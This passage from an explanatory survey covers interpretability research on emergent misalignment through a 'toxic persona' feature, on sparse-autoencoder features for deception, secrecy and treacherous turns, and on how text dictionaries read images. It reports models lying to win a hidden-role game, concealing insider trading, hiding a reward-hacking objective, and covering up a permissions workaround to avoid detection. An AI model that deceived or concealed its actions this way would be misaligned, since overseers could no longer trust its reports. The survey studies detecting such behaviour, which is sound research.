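Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to look for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They reproduced the effect with insecure code and with bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features and came from the model's middle layer, like those for Sonnet. They compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and selected the 1,000 that had risen most. They then steered the original model with each of these features at every token. Ten stood out for producing misaligned answers while keeping incoherent ones to 10% or less.

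The most effective feature was named "toxic persona". In web text, its top-activating examples were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it activated most strongly on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), particularly those that ask the model to play a character. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

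Steering the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona feature produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it reduced their misalignment. The rise in the feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the training datasets that Wang and colleagues examined. When only 5% of the code examples in training were insecure, the feature's activation rose substantially, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% were insecure.

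Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. They suggest that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens whichever characters make those answers more likely, so the model also shows those characters' other habits. Some reasoning models gave more direct signs of this. After OpenAI rewarded a version of its o3-mini model for insecure code, the model's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

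Training on prose about an unrelated subject could also largely undo the effect of insecure code on a model's conversation. Wang and colleagues took the model that insecure code had misaligned and trained it for 35 steps on correct health advice, after which only 0.5% of its answers were still misaligned.

The toxic persona feature differs from Sonnet's unsafe-code feature. Wang and colleagues found it by comparing activations on conversational questions, not on programs. When they used the fine-tuning data instead, it was still among the 100 features whose activation rose most, but that data included bad advice as well as code. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written in real projects. The toxic persona feature's activation barely rose, and after they excluded incoherent models, less than 1% of answers were misaligned.

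The most natural reading is that the two features concern different properties, since a programmer who makes an honest mistake writes vulnerable code without being a malicious character. The comparison with human code is imperfect, however, because incoherence set in after only five to ten training steps, and the models that stayed coherent had therefore received very little training. Wang and colleagues do not rule out that more clearly malicious human data could cause emergent misalignment.

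### Replications in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the feature analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned the models on harmful answers to medical, legal and security questions rather than on vulnerable programs, so their experiments test the persona explanation but not the link with code. Misalignment rates were 17% to 35% after this training and less than 1% after training on good answers. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became weaker.

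They then steered with about 30 features per model, chosen by their labels, and a fifth of these produced misalignment. The most effective, a feature for a harmful jailbreak character in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, more than fine-tuning had. Subtracting a feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced a misaligned Gemma 2 model's rate of misaligned answers to about 1%. Features that were good at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it.

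These are the best results of many attempts. For comparison, Vetter and colleagues drew 50 features at random for each model from the 200 that had shifted most. They measured the highest misalignment rate each feature could produce without too much incoherence. In the three models for which they give figures, this rate averaged 0.2% or less for the random features and between 2.2% and 4.6% for the features chosen by label. The labels therefore helped to find effective features, but the average chosen feature produced far less misalignment than the 62% example.

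Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the effective features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same material did after a language model turned it into questions and answers. This fits OpenAI's finding about human-written code, and it means that a text can strongly activate a persona feature without misaligning a model trained on it.

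Nadaf compared code more directly with other subjects, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and no sparse autoencoder. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Any difference in activations over the answer's words therefore came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted the main directions of this difference for each of four subjects, including code. On a scale where identical sets of directions score 1 and random ones about 0.0008, the sets overlapped by 0.51 on average. Directions for writing style overlapped more, at 0.80, so part of the score may come from giving similar instructions in every subject.

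Removing a version of these shared directions throughout a fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked that learning rather than just stopping it from generalising. For insecure code, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* cites an experiment by Casademunt and colleagues that removed selected directions during training and reduced misalignment about tenfold. Those directions came from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, rather than from a sparse autoencoder.

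Nadaf's results also give mixed evidence on how the intention behind the code affects misalignment. The first training step moved the model slightly more towards misaligned answers when the code was insecure than when the same code had an educational purpose. After full training, however, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. Betley and colleagues found the reverse, but Nadaf used a smaller model and the rates were low overall.

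### Other explanations of emergent misalignment

Loss of safety training cannot fully explain why bad training data makes a model misaligned. Wang and colleagues used bad data to train a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that the model loses the ability to keep characters apart, rather than adopting a malicious one. When the original models played an explicitly toxic character, their scores for care and fairness fell. Those scores stayed high in most models trained on insecure code, which would be odd if the training had merely selected a toxic character. On this view, the toxic persona feature might be active because the model is confusing several characters. Steering alone cannot show whether this is right, because a feature could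 push an original model into a toxic role and still be active for another reason in a model trained on insecure code.

Another explanation is that feature directions overlap. According to Vetter and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues found that fine-tuning data is more likely to cause misalignment if its features lie close to toxic ones. Strengthening one direction also partly strengthens its neighbours, so training on insecure code could activate a toxic feature just because the two directions are close. Templeton and colleagues found that nearby directions in Sonnet often have related meanings, but closeness does not guarantee this. If the meanings are unrelated, a change could spread from code to conversation without any feature that represents wrongdoing in both.

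## Features for deception, secrecy and inner conflict

The toxic persona feature concerns the kind of character who is speaking. Templeton and colleagues also found features in Sonnet for what people in a text do and feel, such as keeping a secret, waiting for the right moment to strike or struggling with a dilemma. They hope such features might eventually help researchers tell when a model is deceiving its users. They report no tests of these features on code or images, so the evidence is narrower than for the unsafe-code and backdoor features.

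### Secrets, patience and betrayal

Templeton and colleagues published snippets from the twenty texts that most strongly activated each of their main example features. Many are lines of film dialogue, while others come from online forums or discussions of business.

| Feature | Description | Published examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1M/268551 | secrecy or discreetness | talk of "black ops"; advice that you needn't tell anyone what you did; a suggestion that someone could have donated under a pseudonym |
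| 34M/24580545 | biding time, hiding strength | a man who "held his peace for nearly ten years"; a call to endure a humiliation because the army is too weak |
| 34M/29589962 | treacherous turns | a buyer who uses bait-and-switch tactics in a takeover; a prosecutor who breaks a promise after a confession |
| 34M/25989927 | people fooling, tricking or deceiving others | a one-line description only |
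| 1M/284095 | internal conflicts and dilemmas | a character in "a terrible quandary" |

The word "secret" appears in only one of the secrecy feature's five published snippets, so the feature does not depend on that word. It doesn't depend on deceit either, since someone who donates under a pseudonym isn't necessarily misleading anyone. If this feature is active while a model writes to a user, the model might be lying, but it might also be protecting a password or planning a surprise party.

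Three of the five snippets for the biding-time feature contain "bide" or "biding", so a feature that responded only to those words would explain most of them. The two in the table contain neither word, which suggests that the feature also responds to the idea.

In AI safety, a treacherous turn means that an AI cooperates while it is weak and betrays people once it is strong enough to succeed. None of the published snippets for the treacherous-turn feature concerns an AI. One describes technology companies that promise to make the world better and bring in advertising "once they achieve platform dominance". In another, a speaker fears that a woman will run off as soon as things go her way. The snippets describe similar events with hardly any shared vocabulary, but each has a phrase such as "once", "after", "now that" or "as soon as". A sentence in which a company keeps all its promises once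 the deal is complete could serve as a control. A feature for betrayal should respond much less strongly to that sentence than to the original snippet.

The dictionary that contains the feature for people deceiving others also contains several closely related features. Templeton and colleagues list separate ones for people who are deceived, for people or institutions that mislead the public, and for people who lie about what they have done. A monitor that tracked only one of these features could miss a lie that activated another.

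### The neighbourhood of inner conflict

Templeton and colleagues also mapped the features from all three dictionaries whose directions are closest to that of the inner-conflict feature. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Different regions of the map have different themes, though the boundaries between them aren't sharp. Features for balancing trade-offs lie near features for opposing principles and legal conflict. Features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt lie some distance from both. A judge can weigh privacy against free speech without feeling any distress, so a conflict of principles need not involve an emotional one. Sonnet seems to represent the two as related but distinct, which a single feature labelled "inner conflict" would not show.

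The map describes the directions of neighbouring features, not what activates the central one, so it doesn't establish that feature 1M/284095 responds to legal disputes. Testing this would require comparing the feature's activation on legal texts with its activation on stories about personal dilemmas.

Templeton and colleagues noticed the inner-conflict feature because it was active just before Sonnet falsely claimed to have forgotten a word, in an experiment described later. Activating texts cannot provide this kind of evidence. They had not predicted the activation, and they give it as an example of what researchers might miss if they trained probes only for concepts they already had in mind. It fits the situation, since the user had asked for something that Sonnet could not do. But a model could also face a dilemma while answering honestly, so activity in this feature does not necessarily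 mean that the model is lying.

### Knowing about lies and telling them

Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and lying in the real world. To continue a spy novel, a model has to track which characters are lying, which requires only knowledge of lies. If a user asks for a convincing speech by a con artist, the model also has to produce plausible falsehoods, but it still isn't deceiving the user. It would be lying if, for example, it told a user it had run tests when it knew it had not.

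A feature that responds to stories about deceit is evidence only that the model represents the concept of deceit. The feature may well be inactive when the model actually lies, because a false report about software tests does not describe anyone as deceptive. It may also be active when the model is honest, for instance when it summarises a novel about fraud.

The training data makes this problem worse. Neither the text used to train the dictionaries nor the text used to illustrate their features included assistant conversations. The training text contained many stories of betrayal but probably few examples of an assistant misleading its user, so the dictionaries may have no feature for that kind of deception.

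Templeton and colleagues also asked Sonnet about itself, with questions such as "How are you doing?" and "What is it like to be you?", and excluded features that were also active on a question about the weather. One of the strongest remaining features responds when someone says "I'm fine" or gives another positive but insincere answer. This feature may only reflect what people tend to say next, since "How are you doing?" is the question that usually comes before an insincere "I'm fine", so its activation doesn't show that Sonnet was hiding its feelings. Templeton and colleagues urge caution about all such results and say it is still unclear how the model uses these features.

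### Labelled features during a strategic lie

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features labelled as deception are active when a model lies to win a game. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which some players hide their allegiance. Each model read an invented transcript of five rounds in which it was the leader of the hidden faction. In the sixth round, other players demanded to know which side it was on. The rules forbade lying in speeches, but nobody enforced them.

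All 38 models lied at least once, although DeLeeuw and colleagues had as few as two trials for some of them. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with two lies in ten trials. The prompt told the models to play "ruthlessly to win", and DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that this rules out conclusions about spontaneous deception. The lies were also moves in a game that the user had set up.

The search for matching features used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Four features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most examples of lying. Only one feature, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. The first four were also inactive on selected transcripts from earlier research in which a model acting as a stockbroker concealed insider trading.

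The features may respond to descriptions of deceit and not to deceit itself, which would explain this result. But the game's rules explicitly describe deception and lying, so a feature for the subject should be active there. If the four features were inactive on the rules too, their labels are probably wrong, and the experiment is weak evidence about whether a correctly labelled feature would detect the lie. The secrecy result is also ambiguous, because the rules describe secret roles whether or not the player goes on to lie. Comparing lies with honest answers to the same prompt would help separate these explanations.

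DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried to prevent the lie by steering Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with features from a dictionary made by Goodfire. They replaced the political factions with snails and slugs and tried more than 100 features, hand-picked because their labels related to deception, identity, scheming and similar topics. Llama still claimed to be a snail when they turned the features labelled as deception down to their lowest setting. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool itself worked.

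There were a few exceptions. Turning down three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the output much less coherent. Turning up a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. A feature for people falling for trickery could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise would not. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that many of the features affect how the model expresses a lie rather than whether it lies. They acknowledge that a feature needed for lying might be so closely tied to playing the game that removing it breaks both.

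A second experiment gave a more positive result. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran 149 insider-trading prompts through a version of Llama 70B and compared average feature activations for responses that executed the trade with those for refusals. Plots of the activations clearly separated the two groups, even without using labels. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the features capture ethical decisions. However, the features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". A response that executes a trade naturally contains more trading language than a refusal, so these features may reflect what the responses are about rather than whether they are honest.

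### Starting from the behaviour

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) reports much more successful steering in Qwen 3-4B, a small open model. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the same vector. The study identified 112 deception features by hand and steered with the ten most common, each of which appeared in 55% to 95% of the prompts evaluated.

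Steering away from the ten features made the responses to all the deceptive prompts non-deceptive. Steering towards them made the responses to 21% of the non-deceptive prompts deceptive, but it also made the responses to half of the deceptive prompts non-deceptive. If the features only controlled the amount of deception, steering towards them should not have made so many responses honest. Some of the effect may come from disrupting whatever the model was about to do. Steering equally strongly with unrelated features could test this.

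The contrast with *The Secret Agenda* shows that the failure in Llama was not a general result about learned features and deception. It does not prove that transcoders are better than sparse autoencoders for this purpose, because the models and prompts were also different, and steering ten recurring features together is a stronger intervention than turning down one feature at a time.

In a 2025 study, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Sparse autoencoders were one of the techniques available. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Other researchers later reproduced the model with Llama 3.3 70B and released it publicly.

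*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a forum post, compares feature activations in that public model when it conceals its objective and when it admits it. Forty-three features differed reliably after a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when more features are tested. The difference also appeared in separately released datasets when the analysis covered only the assistant's replies, but disappeared when activations were averaged over the whole conversation.

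This may be one reason deception features can seem inactive. A lie may take up one sentence in a conversation of several thousand words, so averaging over all of them would nearly erase a brief signal. But the forty-three features do not necessarily represent concealment. They could reflect the different words used in a denial and a confession, and a comparison with the model before its special training suggested that some of them reflect existing language patterns that the training had strengthened. The model is also an unusual test case because it was trained to conceal one particular thing, and the same features might not be active when another model lies about something else.

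### Deception features and claims of experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used deception features to investigate whether models are role-playing when they claim to have subjective experience. They told models to focus on their own act of focusing, then asked about any subjective experience. GPT, Claude and Gemini models reported such experience in 66% to 100% of these trials, but most of them almost never did after control prompts, such as a request to write about Roman history.

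They tested this in Llama 3.3 70B with six Goodfire features whose labels mentioned deception or role-play. After the prompt about focus, they asked the model whether it was conscious in that moment and told it to answer honestly. In each trial they steered with two to four of the features, chosen at random. The model said it was conscious in 96% of the 50 trials with the features suppressed and 16% of the 50 trials with them amplified.

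If the model's claims to have experiences were role-play, amplifying role-play features should have made the claims more common. It made them less common, so Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences. They do not conclude that it is conscious.

The argument depends on the features tracking the model's own pretence. To check this, Berg and colleagues applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model's truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and it was higher with suppression in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare. Without the unsteered model's score, we can't tell whether suppression made the model more truthful or amplification made it less truthful. A false answer on TruthfulQA may also be an ordinary mistake, since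 the questions cover things that many people get wrong.

Another possibility is that suppressing the features weakened the effect of the training that teaches commercial models to deny being conscious. Berg and colleagues reply that the steering produced no claims of experience after the control prompts and had little effect on responses to violent, sexual or political requests, which safety training also discourages. That makes a general loss of safety training less likely, but they accept that the steering could have partly undone the training about consciousness. They also note that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, so features for role-play would not reveal it.

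*The Secret Agenda*, by DeLeeuw and colleagues, tested the same Goodfire feature in Llama 3.3 70B as Berg and colleagues, labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Berg and colleagues found that suppressing it made claims of consciousness more common, but DeLeeuw and colleagues found that the model still lied about being a snail when the feature was at either extreme. Berg and colleagues stayed between −0.6 and +0.6, which they describe as the most stable range, while DeLeeuw and colleagues went to −1 and +1. Even so, a feature that controlled lying in general should have had some effect on a plain lie about the model's role. The feature may represent a style of speech or a type of story that affects some answers more than others.

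### Sparse features compared with ordinary probes

Even if no single feature identifies lies, a probe that combines many features might. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) expected sparse features to separate deception more cleanly than ordinary activations, but the same kinds of probe performed similarly when trained on each in Gemma-2-27B. The autoencoder therefore seems to keep most of the information a probe can use, but it doesn't make deception noticeably easier to detect.

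Moustafa and colleagues tested cases closer to actual lying than stories about deceit. Most of the lies come from an existing benchmark, Liars' Bench, which counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model has otherwise shown it believes or knows. The researchers trained probes on one collection of lies and tested them on four others. The table gives results for ordinary activations in another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Each score is the chance that the probe ranks a lie as more deceptive than an honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5.

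| What the model lies about | Probe at one-fifth depth | Probe at two-thirds depth | New probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| a property of itself, such as being an AI | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| answers to questions on hazardous subjects | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column is an optimistic upper limit because its probes were trained on the same kind of lies they were tested on, using the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last answer was deceptive. These probes can distinguish the lies from honest answers using the model's activations, even where the transferred probes fail.

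The scores of 0.14 and 0.13 are well below chance, so the probes consistently ranked the honest answers as more deceptive. In that dataset, the model lies by denying that it knows something. A probe trained on other lies may have learned to detect confident false claims, and a denial of knowledge could resemble a cautious honest answer more than a confident lie. The probes for correct answers discussed earlier failed in the same way on one dataset.

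These results make a single, general feature for lying seem less likely, at least in this model. They are also a reason for caution about the success of the forty-three features and the ten transcoder features, because each set might work only for the kind of deception researchers used to find it. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that what a probe can detect depends substantially on which lies it was trained on.

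### Deception features in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has also used features of this kind to study its newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it initially gave only to selected partners, reports on the model's abilities and safety tests. It describes large-scale monitoring of internal activations during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It also examines cases where the model covered up wrongdoing. In one, the model hid a way around restrictions on its permissions, and in another, it hid that it had seen the correct answer to a task.

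According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features have labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To find which features mattered for a particular action, researchers estimated how much each contributed to the model's output. Anthropic also uses natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in text.

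This approach measures features while the model itself is doing something suspicious, which avoids part of the problem with stories about deceit. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* reports signals of concealment in a model that attempted exploits and designed "cleanup to avoid detection". When the transcript already shows a cover-up, such a feature can help researchers judge whether the model represented its action as concealment or was just tidying up files.

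The labels still need careful interpretation. If the feature for guilt and shame were active during a cover-up, the model might be representing the act as something people feel guilty about, as it would when processing a novel. The feature's activity would not establish that the model felt guilt or intended to do wrong. TechRadar also reports that researchers detected hidden awareness of being evaluated in 7.6% of interactions. This could affect tests of deception features, because a model that recognises a test may behave more honestly than in ordinary use.

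## How a dictionary trained on text responds to images

Several of the Sonnet features described so far, including those for unsafe code and backdoors, respond to photographs, although none of the three dictionaries was trained on images. This requires the model to turn pictures into the same kind of vector as words. The vector for a photograph of a bridge also has to share a direction with the vectors for text about that bridge. A model's design guarantees that the vectors have the same form, but researchers have to check whether they share directions. The results differ between models, layers and ways of training the dictionary.

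### From pixels to the residual stream

The best-documented examples of this process are open models that follow the plan of LLaVA, an early open model that answers questions about pictures. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, built one from two existing networks, the image half of CLIP and Google's small language model Gemma-2-2b-it. A picture passes through it in five steps:

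1. The software cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14, gives 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches.
2. A vision encoder, in this case CLIP's, turns each patch into a vector. The encoder is a transformer, so the vector for one patch also reflects the rest of the picture.
3. An adapter multiplies each vector by a matrix, which gives it the same length as the language model's own token vectors.
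4. The 256 resulting vectors enter the language model's input ahead of the user's question, as if they were the vectors of 256 words.
5. The language model's layers process the whole sequence. Each patch has its own residual stream, just as a word does.

Venhoff and colleagues trained only a new adapter, first on 595,000 pictures with captions and then on 665,000 examples of instructions and responses, and left both networks unchanged. Because the language model cannot change, it will produce the right caption only if the adapter supplies vectors it can already use. Training therefore pushes the adapter's output towards directions that the model learned from text.

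A sparse autoencoder trained on text can encode the vector at an image patch, because the encoder accepts any list of $D$ numbers. It will nearly always return some active features, whether or not they relate to the picture. Those features are informative only if the language model represents the contents of pictures along the directions it uses for text.

### A photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge

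Templeton and colleagues found that three other simple Sonnet features respond to relevant pictures, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. In text, these three respond to brain science, transport infrastructure and tourist attractions.

The bridge feature ranked first for the bridge photograph only after the researchers filtered out features that were also active on the picture of Taylor Swift. The invented dictionary from earlier shows how a feature can respond to almost any image. Feature 1, with direction $(1, 0, 0)$, stood for Python code, and feature 5, with direction $(0, -0.6, -0.8)$, stood for a mistake. Suppose every picture adds 6 to the first number. A photograph of a mistake then gives $(6, -3, -4)$ instead of $(0, -3, -4)$. Feature 5 still has an activation of 5, but feature 1 now ranks first with 6, even though the photograph contains no Python code. An unrelated picture might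 give $(6, 0, 0)$, which activates only feature 1. Filtering out the features active on that picture removes feature 1 and leaves feature 5 at the top.

The filter can only remove features, so it cannot have made the bridge feature respond to the photograph. Ranking first among the remaining features is still impressive in a dictionary of millions. But a portrait of a singer is an easy comparison, because it does not remove features for water, hills or steel towers. A photograph of Lisbon's 25 de Abril Bridge, another red suspension bridge, would be a harder test of whether the feature is specific to this bridge.

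A success rate for images can't be calculated from hand-picked pictures. To measure specificity in text, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations of each of the four simple features on a scale from 0 to 3, and strong activations scored well. For a comparable figure on images, researchers would need a random sample of photographs to count how often the bridge feature was active without the bridge and how often it failed to respond to the bridge.

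### The layer where pictures meet text features

Venhoff and colleagues used many pictures and looked at every layer. They could do so because Gemma Scope has dictionaries for all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b. They made three measurements at the positions of the image patches:

- how badly the text dictionary reconstructed each vector
- what fraction of the dictionary's features were active
- whether the labels of the strongest features matched the picture

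For comparison, they also gave the model text-only versions of the same examples, with the relevant facts about the picture written out.

Venhoff and colleagues ran the label test on 1,000 examples. They first removed features active on more than 5% of the pictures. This filter serves the same purpose as the Taylor Swift filter but uses a whole collection of images. They also removed features active on more than 0.5% of the text originally used to write the labels. They then took the three most active features for each picture and asked GPT-4o whether any of their labels strongly matched something in the picture. They excluded the tokens of the user's question because it often names objects in the picture and would have activated the right features anyway.

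All three measurements levelled off around layer 18. In earlier layers, the dictionary used many features to describe a patch and still reconstructed it poorly. By layer 18, it needed about as few features as for text, and the labels matched the pictures much more often. The adapter delivers its vectors at the language model's input, so much of the alignment between pictures and text must happen in the model's own layers.

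This test counts pictures with a match, so it doesn't measure how many features respond to both text and images. It is also fairly lenient, since a picture needs only one good label out of three to count as a match. Pairing each picture with labels from a different picture would show how often matches occur by chance.

Layer 18 is about 70% of the way up the model, whereas the Sonnet dictionaries come from halfway up. In this Gemma model, a dictionary from the middle would have been too early to describe images well. Sonnet may bring images and text together at an earlier layer, but a negative result from one layer would be weak evidence about the others.

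Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same late-layer match in two sizes of Gemma 2 but not in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, the dictionary reconstructed image patches poorly at every layer, too many features were active, and few feature labels matched the pictures.

The Llama model could still use the pictures. On POPE, a test of recognizing whether particular objects are present, it was right 76.6% of the time with one of the vision encoders. The information must have been in its activations, in a form that the text dictionary couldn't describe. Kravets and colleagues conclude that Llama's internal space is harder for an adapter to reach without guidance. The dictionaries could also be partly responsible, since Llama's and Gemma's came from different projects.

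Kravets and colleagues then added the text dictionary's reconstruction error on image patches, measured in the language model's first five layers, to the adapter's training loss. This pushed the adapter to produce vectors that text features describe well. Image representations then resembled text from the first layer in both Gemma and Llama. With DINOv2, a vision encoder trained on images without captions, the rate of matching labels in the smaller Gemma model roughly tripled on average. The Llama model's POPE score with the same encoder rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, although the smaller Gemma model did slightly worse on several other tests.

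Text features can therefore describe much of what these models need from a picture. But this isn't evidence that an ordinary model would use them, because the training rewarded the adapter for fitting the dictionary. The result for Sonnet is more surprising because Templeton and colleagues applied a text dictionary to a model that had already been trained.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared features more directly in LLaVA 1.5. For categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it listed the 1% of features most active on text about the category and the 1% most active on pictures of it. The two lists overlapped for most of the categories examined. The paper describes this analysis as preliminary and qualitative. Two random lists of that length would share about 1% of their members, but features that respond to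 nearly everything would also appear on both lists, so the right baseline is the overlap between text about one category and pictures of another.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu and colleagues proposed a broader account in 2024, the semantic hub hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a language model represents inputs with similar meanings close together in a shared space, whether the inputs are different human languages, code, arithmetic or images. The layers near the input would handle what is specific to each medium, and the shared space would appear in later layers.

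The late match in Gemma fits the hub hypothesis well. Gemma's language model had learned from text alone, and Venhoff and colleagues left it unchanged when they attached the vision encoder, so any hub it used for images must already have existed. The Llama result fits less well. Llama might still have a hub in directions that the dictionary lacks, but then the hypothesis wouldn't help anyone read images with a text dictionary.

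A hub also doesn't guarantee shared features. Even when the vectors for a photograph and its caption are close together, an autoencoder can represent them with different features, because a large dictionary may contain several features with similar directions. Evidence for the hypothesis concerns the model's vectors, so researchers still have to examine the dictionaries to find out whether any one feature spans the media.

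### Features confined to one medium

A dictionary trained on both text and pictures can learn features that respond only to pictures. The next experiments mostly used models like CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Training brings the vector for a picture close to the vector for its caption. The dictionaries therefore describe one vector for a whole picture or caption, usually from the end of the encoder, rather than a language model's residual stream.

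Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained such dictionaries on CLIP, two versions of a similar system called SigLIP, and a fourth model, AIMv2. They used 600,000 vectors from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. For each feature, they calculated a modality score from its average activation on images and on text:

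$$\text{modality score} = \frac{\text{average on images}}{\text{average on images} + \text{average on text}}$$

A feature that responds only to images scores 1, one that responds only to text scores 0, and one that responds equally to both scores 0.5. Most features in all four models scored close to 0 or 1. When the researchers gave more weight to the features with the highest average activation, almost none of the weight fell between these extremes. This seems to be evidence against features shared between images and text, particularly in models trained to match pictures with captions.

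Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder itself causes part of the separation. Many features had activations skewed towards either images or text, even though their directions were hardly any use for telling the two apart. The autoencoder keeps only the strongest matches and sets the rest to zero, which can exaggerate a small difference. Suppose it keeps only scores above 3. A feature for surfboards that scores 3.2 on captions and 2.8 on the matching photographs will seem to respond only to text, although it fits both almost equally well.

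They also found pairs of features, one for each medium, that had similar directions and were active on matching pictures and captions. For example, an image feature for surfboards was linked to a cluster of text features for related descriptions. The model can therefore connect a picture with its caption even if the dictionary has no single feature for both.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about how many features are shared. They studied six models of the same kind, including CLIP and both versions of SigLIP, and trained the dictionaries on a million vectors from LAION, a large collection of captioned images from the web. They assumed that a shared concept should have the same average squared activation in both media, and changed the training to favour dictionaries with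 this property:

$$\text{loss} = \text{usual loss} - \beta \cdot \frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b} \mathbf{z}_j^{\text{image}} \cdot \mathbf{z}_j^{\text{text}}$$

The vectors $\mathbf{z}_j^{\text{image}}$ and $\mathbf{z}_j^{\text{text}}$ list the feature activations for picture $j$ and its caption, rescaled to length 1, and $b$ is the number of pairs in a batch. Their dot product is largest when the same features are active in the same proportions in the picture and the caption. The weight $\beta$ was only about 0.0001, and the reconstructions were almost as good as before.

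With this small change, the great majority of features responded to both images and text. A few still responded to only one medium. Some of these were very strong and behaved like constant markers that an input was an image or a text, much like the number that every picture adds in the invented example. Others responded to details with no counterpart in the other medium, such as bad cropping in pictures.

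Dhimoïla and colleagues also estimated how much of the match between pictures and captions came from shared features, compared with features confined to one medium. A ratio above 1 means shared features contributed more.

| Model | Ordinary dictionary | Dictionary trained to align media |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.33 | 4.23 |
| CLIP, large | 1.57 | 4.09 |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07 | 16.02 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 8.74 | 16.58 |
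| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.71 | 1.48 |

The ratio rose more than tenfold in the smaller CLIP model and by a factor of 1.6 to 4 in the other five models. The paper nevertheless describes the improvement as more than tenfold across models.

The new loss rewards the kind of feature that the researchers then found, so the result could be circular. They tested for this on artificial data whose true concepts they knew. The extra reward did not change how well the autoencoder recovered shared concepts that had different directions in the two media, but it raised accuracy from 0.29 to 0.52 when the directions were identical. On the real models, they removed every feature confined to one medium and checked whether the system could still match pictures with captions. Five models did almost as well as before, while the smaller CLIP model got noticeably worse. The shared features therefore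 seem to carry most of the information those five models need for matching.

The number of shared features depends heavily on how researchers train the dictionary, so a count from one dictionary does not establish a fact about the model. Even without the extra reward, the ratio for the smaller CLIP model ranged from 0.33 to 1.98 across five standard kinds of autoencoder. The kind that Papadimitriou and colleagues used had a ratio of 0.97.

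Sonnet's dictionaries avoid this problem because they could not learn an image-only feature from text, but they have no suitable features for purely visual properties, such as blur or cropping. The autoencoder must either leave these properties out of its reconstruction or express them with text features whose meanings may have little to do with the picture. This could be one reason some of Sonnet's features respond to almost any image. Dhimoïla and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their results hold for models that generate text.

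### From an image feature to words

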